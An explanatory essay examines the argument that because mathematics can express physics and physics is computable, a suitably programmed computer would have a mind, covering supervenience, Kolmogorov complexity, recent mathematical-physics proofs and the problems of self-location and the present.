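# Whether the universe can be fully expressed mathematically, and what follows for physicalism about minds

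## The argument from mathematical physics to computational minds

The argument from mathematical physics to computational minds is a line of reasoning in the philosophy of mind for the conclusion that a computer running the right program would have a mind. It starts from the success of physics in describing nature with equations, and adds the claims that nothing exists over and above the physical and that a computer can reproduce any physical process. Physicists and computer scientists have defended versions of the argument. Some critics reject its conclusion even though they agree that the brain is a physical organ and that nothing else produces the mind.

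In *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (1998) attributes the popularity of physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, to the successes of physics since about 1900. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum theory to explain a basic kind of chemical bond, and by 1960 physicists had used it to explain superconductivity. This record helps explain why many people expect the equations of physics to eventually describe brains, and minds along with them, though Butterfield does not present the record as proof of physicalism.

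### How people make the argument

In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a May 2016 talk, Scott Aaronson reported that the default answer among computer scientists is "obviously yes". His colleagues reason that people are machines under the laws of physics, that people are conscious, and that silicon could do whatever brain tissue does. They support this with a thought experiment: if a surgeon replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, at which chip would consciousness disappear? Aaronson finds consciousness more mysterious than they do and only partly shares their view.

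David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues more directly from physics. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate everything the laws of physics make physical objects do, in any level of detail. Since brains are physical objects, he concludes that artificial general intelligence, a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, must be possible. He also holds that such a program would be a person once it was running.

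Mark O'Brien's version, from 2014, is more compact. Peter Hankins summarised it on the blog Conscious Entities, and it has two premises:

- Naturalism is true.
- The laws of physics are computable, so a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as anyone wants.

Naturalism here means that the world ultimately consists of physical processes and contains nothing supernatural (roughly, nothing mental that does not reduce to something non-mental). If both premises hold, a computer could in principle simulate a whole person in a room, down to the electrons. O'Brien was sure that nobody would ever do this in practice, but thought that a critic who denied it was possible even in principle would have to accept supernaturalism or find something uncomputable in physics. The two premises do not establish that the simulated person would have a mind. O'Brien needed further considerations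 to conclude that, and Hankins disputed them.

An even shorter version of the argument circulates in online discussion. It holds that consciousness is a physical process, that every physical process can be described as a computation, and that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can model every computation. It concludes that a Turing machine can produce consciousness. The premises are about describing and modelling a process, while the conclusion is about producing one.

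### The four steps

A fuller version includes the claim about mathematics from which the others are supposed to flow:

1. Mathematics can fully express the universe.
2. So there are no non-physical facts, and minds are physical.
3. The mathematics of physics is computable.
4. So a computer running the right program would have a mind.

Steps 1 and 3 are premises. Step 2 is meant to follow from step 1, and step 4 from steps 2 and 3 together.

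O'Brien's naturalism corresponds to step 2, but O'Brien assumes it, while the four-step argument derives it from the mathematical character of the universe. The online version also assumes that consciousness is physical. A reader who is already a naturalist can therefore skip step 1, but any other reader has only step 1 as a reason to accept step 2. Deutsch's claim about general-purpose computers and O'Brien's second premise both correspond to step 3.

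### What the terms mean

Physicalism is the view that everything is either physical or fully determined by the physical facts. A physicalist about money, for example, accepts that the value of a banknote appears in no equation of physics, but holds that the physical facts about paper, people and their behaviour determine that value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, physicalists accept that the world contains many biological, psychological and social things that do not look physical at first glance.

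Butterfield offers two marks of a physical property but admits that both are vague. First, people can measure the property with a number, and any change in its value follows a law that relates it to other such properties. Second, equations connect it to the properties physicists already know, such as mass and electric charge. There are between a dozen and a hundred of these known properties, depending on how one counts.

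The usual way to make "fix" precise is supervenience. One set of features supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The philosopher David Lewis used the example of a dot-matrix picture, which may be symmetrical or cluttered. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Butterfield applies the idea to a person who sees yellow for two seconds. If the mental supervenes on the physical, a duplicate that matches this person down to the smallest particle, in matching surroundings, also sees yellow. Butterfield put this case to philosophy undergraduates at the start of a course, before arguing for physicalism, and most answered confidently that the duplicate would see yellow.

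A non-physical fact is one that could have been different while every physical fact stayed the same. If two people in matching surroundings could be alike atom for atom while one had a toothache and the other felt nothing, the toothache would be a non-physical fact.

This definition needs care in two places, one of which is its treatment of absences. Philosophers imagine a world physically identical to ours that contains one extra experience with no causes or effects. A physicalist about our world need not call that other world impossible. Frank Jackson therefore proposed comparing our world only with its minimal physical duplicates, worlds that copy everything physical and contain nothing else. With this change, the absence of such experiences from our world does not count as a non-physical fact, though the presence of one would.

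The other place is the word "could". Suppose pains are something over and above brain states, but a strict law of nature attaches a pain to every brain state of a certain kind. As long as the law holds, no two people can differ in their pains without differing in their brains. Supervenience therefore holds, yet most people would call this world dualist. Butterfield formulates physicalism in terms of what the actual laws of nature allow, and he acknowledges that this formulation may be too easy to satisfy. To count such pains as non-physical, one has to read "could" more widely, so that it includes cases where the law linking pains to brains fails but all the physics stays the same.

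Causal closure is the claim that if a physical event has a cause, or a fixed chance of happening, physical events alone cause it or fix its chance. When a cook snatches a hand away from a hot pan, closure implies that events in the skin, nerves and muscles produce the movement and that nothing non-physical contributes. Someone who thinks that an irreducibly mental act of will moves the arm denies closure. Closure does not imply physicalism, because it is compatible with non-physical experiences that have no effects.

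A quantity or process is computable if a Turing machine can work it out to any required precision. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. Other formal definitions of calculation turned out to cover exactly the same functions, as Campero, Shiller and colleagues recount in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The square root of 2 is computable because a short program can produce as many of its digits as anyone asks for. The halting problem is not computable, because no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

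The physical Church–Turing thesis applies this idea to nature. Aaronson, who accepts the thesis, states it as the claim that a Turing machine, possibly one with access to randomness, can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision. Deutsch proposed a related principle. In the modified form given in Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015), a universal quantum computer can simulate every finite physical system efficiently and to any desired precision. The efficiency requirement makes this principle stronger than step 3 needs to be. Step 3 concerns only what is possible in principle, so a simulation that ran for longer than the age of the universe would be enough.

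Computationalism is the view that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation, whatever material does it. O'Brien gives the example of falling dominoes that add 1 and 3 by the same logical operations as an electronic circuit. On the computationalist view, neurons and silicon chips could likewise implement the same mind. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls this strong computationalism and distinguishes it from a weak form, on which a scientific theory of cognition has to be computational although minds may not literally be computers. Only the strong form leads to step 4. On the weak form, minds are roughly like the weather, in that forecasters compute what a storm will do without supposing that the storm is a computation.

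"The right computation" can also be understood in different ways. Campero and colleagues point out that two programs can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different procedures, as two sorting methods produce the same sorted list. Some computationalists care only about the overall result and would accept either program. Others think the procedure matters too, so a program that matched a person's every response might still be the wrong one.

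### Why physicalism is not computationalism

Physicalism implies that an exact physical copy of a brain, in the same surroundings, would have whatever mind the original has. It does not settle whether a machine made of other material would have that mind. Computationalism implies that the machine would, provided it carried out the same computation.

The physical facts about a bronze statue fix both its shape and its ability to conduct electricity, so an exact physical copy would match it in both. A plaster cast has the same shape but does not conduct electricity. Someone can therefore be a physicalist about statues without expecting every property to survive a change of material, and the same is true of brains. Physicalism is compatible with having a mind being like having a shape, which a different material can preserve, or like conducting electricity, which depends on the material.

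*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) draws the same distinction in terms of duplication. Duplicating a brain means reproducing its physical constitution, so a system made of something else might have the same organisation without being a duplicate. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat whether that organisation is enough for consciousness as a question about how fine-grained a description must be to settle whether a system is conscious. They distinguish five levels: outward behaviour, computation, the physical system's own causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. A computationalist picks the level of computation, while a physicalist can pick any of the five, or add that only certain materials can support consciousness.

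In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, John Searle (1995) called the brain an organic machine and consciousness a feature of it, as much a part of biology as digestion. On this view, processes among neurons cause consciousness, so a copy that reproduced those processes exactly should be conscious too. Searle accepted that computers can simulate mental processes but denied that running a program is enough for having a mind. He disliked both labels, "materialist" and "dualist", but a physicalist can consistently take the same position on brains and programs.

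Step 4 could also be true while step 2 is false. If dualism is true and experience is something beyond the physical, a law of nature might still give experience to every system with the right computational organisation, a possibility that Campero and colleagues credit to the philosopher David Chalmers. A dualist of this kind would not strictly be a computationalist, because the mind would accompany the computation rather than consist in it. Campero and colleagues also note that some computationalists may hold that the computation has to be analog, running on continuously varying quantities. In that case, a digital computer could not have a mind even if computationalism were true.

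### What is open to question in each step

1. To "fully express" the universe could mean to describe every quantity that physicists can measure, or to leave out nothing whatever, and it is unclear which of these the success of physics supports.
2. A description that omits no physical fact might still omit facts of some other kind, so the completeness of physics may not be enough to show that minds are physical.
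3. Equations can be exact without being computable, and as of 2015, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had deduced Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics.
4. A program could predict everything a brain does and still have no mind if computationalism is false, and neither the physical nature of minds nor the computability of physics establishes that it is true.

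## What it means to express the whole universe in mathematics

Step 1 of the argument is the claim that mathematics can fully express the universe. People can mean at least three things by it. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The list reading: some mathematical object encodes every physical event.
2. The law reading: short mathematical laws and a starting state generate every physical event.
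3. The every-fact reading: the mathematics of physics covers every fact of any kind.

For a swinging pendulum, a table of its position at every hundredth of a second is enough for the list reading. The law reading also requires an equation for calculating that table from the starting angle and speed. On the every-fact reading, the mathematics would also have to determine every other truth about the scene, including what the swing looks like to someone watching it.

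The every-fact reading already contains the conclusion of step 2. If a toothache were a non-physical fact, equations that fixed all the physical facts would not fix the toothache, and the every-fact reading would be false. Anyone who asserts this reading has already ruled out non-physical toothaches and cannot use it as evidence against them. A dualist who doubts step 2 will doubt step 1 for the same reason.

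Dualism could still be true if a defender loosened the reading to allow any mathematics, rather than only the mathematics of physics. A dualist who believes that a law of nature attaches pains to brain states could write that law as an equation, with the pain's intensity as a variable. Mathematics would then express everything in the dualist's universe, including the non-physical pains.

### A list of everything that happens

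The list reading, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, Aaronson discusses the cosmologist Max Tegmark's view that the physical universe is itself a mathematical structure. Aaronson considers it vacuous merely to call the laws of physics mathematical, because people can describe mathematically anything they can describe at all. In the extreme case, the description is a gigantic string of bits that lists everything that will ever happen at every point in spacetime.

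Such a list would exist for any universe. If planets wandered at random or ghosts moved furniture, a long enough string of bits could still record where the planets or the furniture went. The list reading is true of those universes too, so we can't infer from it that ours contains no ghosts. Aaronson asks how scientists would recognise something that mathematics could not describe, and whether they could write papers about it in ordinary words.

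If space and time are continuous, a finite string can record positions only to limited precision. An exact record would need an infinite object, such as a function that assigns a value to every point of spacetime, but mathematics includes many such objects. The string also needs a rule for interpreting it, since the same thousand bits could record a melody or a month of rainfall. Aaronson runs into this problem when he asks what share of all mathematical universes contain nothing but a single cube. Before counting them, someone would have to decide which strings describe a cube.

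### Coin flips and the digits of pi

What the law reading adds is compression. A few equations and a starting state take the place of an enormous list. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure this in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = the smallest length of p, in bits, for which U(p) = x

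Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and p is a program for it. Using a different computer or programming language changes the answer by at most a constant, because a program for one can run on the other with a translator attached.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can always produce the result by containing it in full, which takes slightly more than a million bits. A much shorter program almost certainly does not exist, because there are far more sequences than short programs. There are 2^1,000,000 possible sequences but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in 2^20, or about one in a million, can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

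The first million binary digits of pi look as disorderly as a million coin flips, with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros and no visible pattern. Yet a program of perhaps 250 characters can calculate them. At eight bits per character, that is 2,000 bits, one five-hundredth of the output's length. To get a billion digits, a programmer only has to change the number at which the program stops. A billion coin flips, by contrast, would almost certainly need a program of about a billion bits.

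According to the law reading, the history of the universe is more like the digits of pi than like the coin flips. Finding a short program that generates a string proves that the string is compressible, but failing to find one proves very little. Someone given the digits of pi without a label might search for years and conclude that they were random.

Quantum mechanics seems to make some events truly random. When a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, it either passes through or bounces off, and the theory gives each outcome a probability of one half. Aaronson does not think this makes the laws any less lawlike. Physicists have a perfect algorithm for calculating the probabilities from the initial state, the rule for how it changes and the choice of measurement. But for a million photons, the algorithm only gives the same probability of one half for each photon. If the outcomes are truly random,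 a record of them has a complexity of about a million bits, and no law can shorten it.

Where those million bits belong depends on what quantum mechanics describes:

- If the outcomes are irreducibly random, a complete description, one that leaves out no physical fact, has to include a list of outcomes alongside the laws. The list grows with every event.
- In the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have exact positions and move deterministically. The laws do generate the outcomes, but only from starting positions specified precisely enough to settle every later detection. The bits move into the starting state.
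- In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work of 1957, both outcomes happen, in different branches of the universe. A million photons produce a branch for each of the 2^1,000,000 sequences. The whole may be simple even though nearly every branch is complicated, just as a few lines of code can print every million-bit string in turn. An observer who wants to specify one branch still needs a million bits, which work like an address.

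None of this counts against physicalism, because a photon bouncing off a mirror is a physical event even if there is no further reason why it bounced. But if the outcomes are irreducibly random, the law reading is false as it stands. Its defenders have to weaken it to the claim that short laws and a starting state fix every physical event or its chance of happening.

### The evidence for short laws

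In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo gave the law reading its most famous image when he compared the universe to a book written in the language of mathematics, with triangles, circles and other figures as its characters. He found in his own experiments, for example, that a ball rolling from rest down a slope covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so one short formula replaces a table of measurements. In *The Assayer* he also argued that tastes, smells and colours exist only in the perceiver, so his mathematical account of the universe excluded them from the start.

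The physicist Eugene Wigner presented the modern evidence in his 1960 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*. Wigner was most struck that equations kept working far beyond the data they were based on. Newton could verify his law of gravitation only to about 4 per cent, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. The rules of early quantum mechanics came from simple problems such as the hydrogen atom. When physicists applied them to helium, a two-electron atom that the older theory could not handle, the results matched experiment to about one part in ten million.

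Aaronson, too, takes the real content of "the laws are mathematical" to be that the laws are simple and use structures, such as complex numbers, that mathematicians had found important for their own reasons. He thinks the world could have been otherwise. He adds that the laws look simple only if one sets aside the boundary conditions and the details of our local environment, and he is not sure that one should.

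The mathematician Richard Hamming offered several deflationary explanations in 1980. One was that scientists choose their mathematics to fit. They invented vectors, for example, when single numbers weren't enough to describe forces. Another was that methods of investigation shape what investigators find. Hamming borrowed Arthur Eddington's story of people who fish with a net, examine their catch and conclude that the sea contains no fish below a certain size. Similarly, physicists who look for what they can measure and calculate will fill their books with equations. Hamming concluded that even together, his explanations were not enough. They explain why physics has so many equations better than they explain Wigner's examples. Newton's law proved accurate to decimal places that no one could measure when it was adopted, so scientists can't have chosen it for that accuracy.

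A theory can be extremely accurate without being exact. Newton's law didn't explain a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, a rate at which one full turn around the Sun would take about three million years. To account for it, Einstein had to replace Newton's force with curved spacetime. Wigner warned that false theories, including Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, had also given amazingly accurate results. He imagined that scientists might one day have a theory of consciousness that was as convincing as their physics but conflicted with it.

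The step from past success to completeness is the most disputed part of the case. In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists have confirmed the laws of physics mainly in laboratories and other shielded arrangements. She uses Otto Neurath's example of a banknote that the wind blows across a city square. No physicist can predict where it will land, and Cartwright sees no good reason to believe that the laws of mechanics cover its whole motion. A defender of the law reading can reply that the extreme difficulty of calculating turbulent airflow is enough to explain the failure. When engineers study part of the problem in a wind tunnel, they do not find forces that mechanics cannot accommodate.

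This reply seems right about banknotes. The record gives good reason to expect the known laws to hold where nobody has checked them. But every success in the record concerns quantities that instruments can measure. If there were facts that made no difference to any instrument, physicists would have had the same successes, so the record supports the law reading but not the every-fact reading.

### How exactly physicists can state the laws

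The law reading also assumes that exact laws exist. Physicists rely on general relativity for gravity and on the Standard Model for the known elementary particles and the other three forces, but they have no confirmed theory that combines the two. They have also used the Standard Model's equations for decades without a proof that those equations define a consistent theory.

4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains the problem. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Physicists apply it with well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had defined the theory by axioms and proved that something satisfies them. This is hard because a quantum field fluctuates at every scale, however small, and a careless sum over all the fluctuations is infinite. A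 common strategy is to replace spacetime with a grid of points, where the sums are well defined, and then prove that the results converge to a suitable limit as the grid becomes finer.

Mathematicians had managed this for simpler theories. In *Formalization of QFT* (March 2026), Douglas, Hoback and colleagues presented a proof for the free field in four dimensions, a theory of particles that do not interact. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to test whether long arguments from mathematical physics could be written that way.

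Seven months later, on October 26, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, where the particles do interact. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts in the release as "raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into understanding. Nobel laureate David Gross chaired a five-member committee for this result.

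Because a computer had checked the proof, the committee focused on what the proof established. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on November 25 that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to guarantee that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

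The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, remains open. Proving it would mean showing that every state of the theory other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy above zero. The mass gap is puzzling because gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, have no mass of their own. It also bears on ordinary matter. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks in a human body account for very little of its mass, and that most of the rest comes from the motion and interaction of particles.

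"Pure" means that the theory contains no matter. A universe it described exactly would have gluons but no quarks or electrons, and so no atoms. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, presents the proof as one part of a larger AI result. The other parts concern quantum chromodynamics (which adds quarks) and ways to complete the Standard Model. On November 25 the committee released the rest of the material it held, but it had not yet assessed whether the proofs in it establish what OpenAI announced.

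The weak nuclear force causes a further difficulty because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Handedness describes the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion. Under mild assumptions, particles on a grid come in matching left-handed and right-handed pairs, which removes the difference. For this reason, Craig (2026) writes in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, physicists have lacked a complete definition of the Standard Model since its inception, even though experiments have confirmed it across eighteen powers of ten in energy. Craig constructed a candidate definition on a grid, and OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* describes how the model GPT-6 Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof. The construction does not settle whether the interacting theory has a limit as the grid spacing shrinks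 to zero.

Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with overcoming the obstacles and describes a variant. A computer could carry out Witten's version in principle, but in practice the usual method of random sampling fails because it treats the contributions to a sum as probabilities, and here they are not all positive. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) adds that after half a century of work on such grids, nobody has simulated a theory of this kind while exactly preserving the symmetry on which its forces depend.

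These results are all mathematical theorems or constructions. They can establish that a set of equations defines something, but only experiments can establish that nature matches it. None of them covers gravity. These gaps may not matter much for an argument about minds, since brain processes take place at energies where physicists' approximations have passed very precise tests. But an argument that assumes physicists have already expressed the whole universe in exact mathematics relies on a false premise.

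### Which observer I am

Suppose physicists wrote down the history of every particle in the universe. Some philosophers think that someone could read this whole description and still not know which person in it they are. Imagine two exact duplicates in identical windowless rooms, one in Rome and the other in Lima. Each could study the complete description of both and still wonder, "Which of these two am I?"

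The philosopher John Perry brought such cases to prominence in the 1970s. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that someone was making a mess, but only the thought "I am making a mess" changed his behaviour. No description, such as "the bearded man in the third aisle", could have replaced "I" in that thought unless he also believed that he was that man. In an earlier paper, Perry imagined Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a detailed biography of himself and a full account of the library, but still does not know who or where he is.

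David Lewis gave an extreme example of this idea in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If their situation is possible, someone can know everything about what the world is like and still have something to learn.

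Lewis was a physicalist, and he did not conclude that the world contains an extra ingredient. He held that a god who discovers he is the one on the tallest mountain learns no new proposition. The god correctly assigns himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which he has because of where he is. Similarly, a city map can show every street and still not help a tourist who doesn't know where he is on it.

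The definition of a non-physical fact gives the same result. If every physical fact about the two rooms stays the same, the person in Rome who thinks "I am in Rome" is still right, and the person in Lima who thinks the same is still wrong. Neither thought could change in truth without a physical difference. Lewis's case is also hard to use in support of dualism, because his gods know every proposition, including any about souls or ghosts, and still don't know which god they are. If failing to specify which person is "I" refuted physicalism, it would also refute every other account that describes the world from outside.

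Some philosophers find this too quick, because a person in one of the rooms may feel that it is a further, surprising fact that they have this experience rather than the duplicate's. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers allowed that such a fact may have to count as basic, though he considered it very thin compared with the facts about consciousness. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the whole tradition in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), arguing that thoughts about oneself have no special role in explaining action. The physicalist reply does not need their stronger claim, because Perry can be right that "I" is indispensable in thought even if no special fact in the world corresponds to it.

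The same problem arises on an enormous scale in the many-worlds interpretation. The physicist who sent a million photons at the mirror has a successor in every branch, and no successor can learn from a short description of all the branches which sequence they saw. If Lewis is right, the million bits that specify the sequence give the successor's location among the branches and add nothing to the description of the whole.

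### What time it is now

A description of all of history includes the date and time of every event, but no entry is labeled "now". In another of Perry's examples, a professor wants to attend a meeting on time and knows that it starts at noon, yet he sits still in his office. At noon he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. The reply that works for "I" also works here. When the professor thinks "it is noon now" at noon, the time of the thought makes it true.

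Many people find the reply less convincing about time than about persons. Hardly anyone believes that one person is objectively special, but it is natural to believe that the present is, and that the past has gone and the future is not yet real. The philosopher Arthur Prior argued for this view of time in 1959. Someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" after a painful ordeal does not seem to be glad that the ordeal ends before the date of the remark, since that was just as true before the ordeal. Those who deny that the present is special answer that relief is useful after an ordeal and not before it, and that this explains its timing.

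In his 1963 intellectual autobiography, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap recalled that Einstein worried seriously about the "Now". Einstein said that it meant something special to people but had no place in physics. Carnap answered that science could in principle cover everything about it. Physicists could describe the order of events, and psychologists could explain why people experience the past, present and future differently.

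Einstein's own theory gives the strongest reason to side with Carnap. In special relativity, which distant events are happening now depends on how an observer is moving. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. For someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the events happening there now are about four days later than for someone standing still beside them. If there is one true present for the whole universe, at least one of these two people is wrong about it, and no known experiment can determine which.

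A believer in a special present can respond that relativity is incomplete and that nature has a preferred division into past and future which instruments do not detect. That position creates a problem for the argument from mathematics to minds. If a different moment could be present while everything in the physical description stayed the same, then which moment is present is a non-physical fact, and step 2 is false for a reason unrelated to minds. If it is a physical fact that physicists have overlooked, then their equations, however exact, are not yet a complete description.

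## From a complete physics to the absence of non-physical facts

Suppose physicists one day have laws and a starting state that determine every physical event or its probability. According to step 2 of the argument, it would follow that there are no non-physical facts. We can see how much of this inference is sound by imagining a universe far simpler than ours.

### A universe with one digit

Picture a universe whose whole physical state is a single digit that changes once a second. Write s(t) for the digit at time t. Someone who watches it for long enough finds a law:

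s(t+1) = f(s(t)), where f adds 3 and keeps only the last digit

Starting from 2, the digits run 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0 and so on. Suppose this universe also contains q, which can be on or off.

If q affects the digit, f is not the complete law. For example, if the digit rises by 4 whenever q is on, the observer will eventually see a 5 followed by a 9 and have to replace f with a law that mentions q. So if f is complete, there is no q that affects the digit.

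If q never affects the digit, the sequence is the same whether q is on, off, flickering or absent. The law f describes s completely, but nobody can deduce from it whether q exists. Since q could have been absent without changing any digit, its presence would be a non-physical fact.

There is also an in-between case, in which a law predicts perfectly but leaves out something that helps produce the outcome. Suppose the digit determines whether q is on, with q on for even digits and off for odd ones. Then q could help produce each new digit, and f would still predict the whole sequence, because anyone who knows the digit already knows the state of q.

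The same reasoning applies to laws that give only chances. If q changes the chance of some outcome, the original law gave the wrong chance. A complete physics therefore rules out non-physical things that change the course of physical events. A defender of step 2 needs another premise to rule out non-physical facts altogether.

### Candidates for the missing premise

One way to get from a complete physics to the absence of non-physical facts is to add the clause "and that is all there is". A list of twelve guests doesn't imply that no thirteenth guest came, unless someone adds that the list is complete. Bertrand Russell made this point about facts in general in his 1918 lectures on logical atomism. Frank Jackson builds such a clause into the definition of physicalism through the idea of a minimal physical duplicate, which contains everything physical and nothing else. In *Constructing the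 World* (2012), David Chalmers argues that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from the physical truths, the truths about experience, the reasoner's own place and time, and a separate statement that this is all.

In the one-digit universe, the law, the starting digit and the clause "that is all" together imply that there is no q. But no study of the digits could establish the clause, and someone who believes in q will reject it while accepting the law and the starting digit. Such a clause is a legitimate part of a description of the world. Dualists also need one, such as "physical things and experiences, and that is all", to exclude undetectable angels. But the physicalist's version states the conclusion of step 2 without giving any reason to believe it.

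Simplicity might be a reason to leave out q, since a theory with f alone predicts the digits as well as one that adds an idle q, and it is shorter. *A Philosophical Tautology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds an argument about evidence. The author imagines an AI inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI discovers arithmetic and marvels at how useful it is. The rules and the initial cells determine everything it observes and concludes, so nothing outside the grid can explain what it observes. The author infers that people can never have evidence for non-physical things, and that Occam's razor, the preference for theories that assume less, counts against them. When a commenter objected that the simplest adequate explanation need not be physical, the author conceded that the verdict can depend on how one measures simplicity.

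Occam's razor works well against undetectable angels, which nobody has any reason to believe in. A toothache is different because the person who has it notices the ache, rather than assuming it to explain why they are holding their jaw. Many philosophers conclude that a theory has to account for the ache. The objection that people can have no evidence of a thing without effects assumes that all evidence comes through effects. Philosophers dispute that assumption for pain, though it is plausible for planets.

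### The Core Theory

Physicists don't yet have a complete physics. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that for the purpose of understanding brains they have something just as good. According to Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, physicists already know all the laws that underlie everyday life. These laws make up the Core Theory, which consists of the Standard Model and general relativity for weak gravity. The name comes from Frank Wilczek, who argued in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested its equations far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires. Carroll writes the theory as one formula:

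A = ∫ (k < Λ) [Dg][DA][Dψ][DΦ] exp{ i ∫ d⁴x √(−g) [ R/(16πG) − ¼ F_μν F^μν + iψ̄γ^μ D_μψ + |D_μΦ|² − V(Φ) + (ψ̄_L^i Y_ij Φ ψ_R^j + h.c.) + Σ O^(a)(Λ) ] }

The A on the left is the amplitude for the fields of nature to go from one arrangement to another. Squaring its size gives the probability. The other parts are:

- **∫ [Dg][DA][Dψ][DΦ]** adds up contributions from every possible history of four sorts of field: gravity (g), the other forces (A), matter (ψ) and the Higgs field (Φ).
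- **k < Λ** restricts the sum to waves with momentum below a cutoff, Λ.
- **exp{ i ... }** turns each history into a complex number, so that histories can reinforce or cancel one another.
- **∫ d⁴x √(−g)** sums the terms in the inner brackets over all of space and time, allowing for curvature.
- **R/(16πG)** is gravity. R measures the curvature of spacetime and G is Newton's constant.
- **−¼ F_μν F^μν** covers electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces.
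- **iψ̄γ^μ D_μψ** describes how electrons, quarks and other matter particles move and how the forces act on them.
- **|D_μΦ|² − V(Φ)** gives the energy of motion and the potential energy of the Higgs field.
- **(ψ̄_L^i Y_ij Φ ψ_R^j + h.c.)** connects the Higgs field to matter and gives particles such as the electron their mass. The letters "h.c." stand for a matching term that keeps the total a real number.
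- **Σ O^(a)(Λ)** is an endless series of corrections, which become negligible at energies far below the cutoff.

Carroll sets the cutoff at 10^11 electronvolts for each interaction between particles, because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider and elsewhere have explored energies up to that level. Pulling an electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electronvolts, and the bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts. The chemistry of living things stays below 100 electronvolts, so to be wrong about brains, the theory would have to fail at energies below a billionth of the highest tested. The theory also applies only where gravity is weak, which excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. The formula does not cover dark matter. Because of the cutoff, Carroll doesn't need a theory that is well defined at arbitrarily small scales.

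Carroll thinks the Core Theory, unlike Newton's law of gravity, specifies the range in which it works, as all effective field theories do. Within that range, it could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields might behave differently than it predicts, which would require corrections much larger than physicists expect or experiments allow, or there might be unknown fields.

An unknown particle that affected neurons would have to interact with ordinary matter much more strongly than neutrinos do. About 10^21 neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one of them hits an atom in the body. But if a particle can interact with electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create it. Physicists at CERN looked for such particles by measuring how quickly the Z boson decays, since every extra light particle would speed up the decay. Their result corresponded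 to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, which fits the three known kinds and rules out another. Colliders could have missed very heavy particles, but these would have to be so rare that a litre of space held only a few. Experiments still allow a new force a billion times stronger than gravity at a distance of a thousandth of a millimetre, but it would have only 10^-27 of the strength of electromagnetism.

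All this makes a strong case that no unknown particle or force affects what the brain does. But Carroll acknowledges that the argument assumes the world is entirely physical, so it cannot support step 2.

### Carroll's dilemma

Carroll gave a separate argument about minds the same year, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. Given the complete quantum state of a brain, the Core Theory predicts how that state will evolve. Anyone who thinks the world has irreducibly mental aspects must therefore either change the known laws or accept that those aspects make no difference to behaviour.

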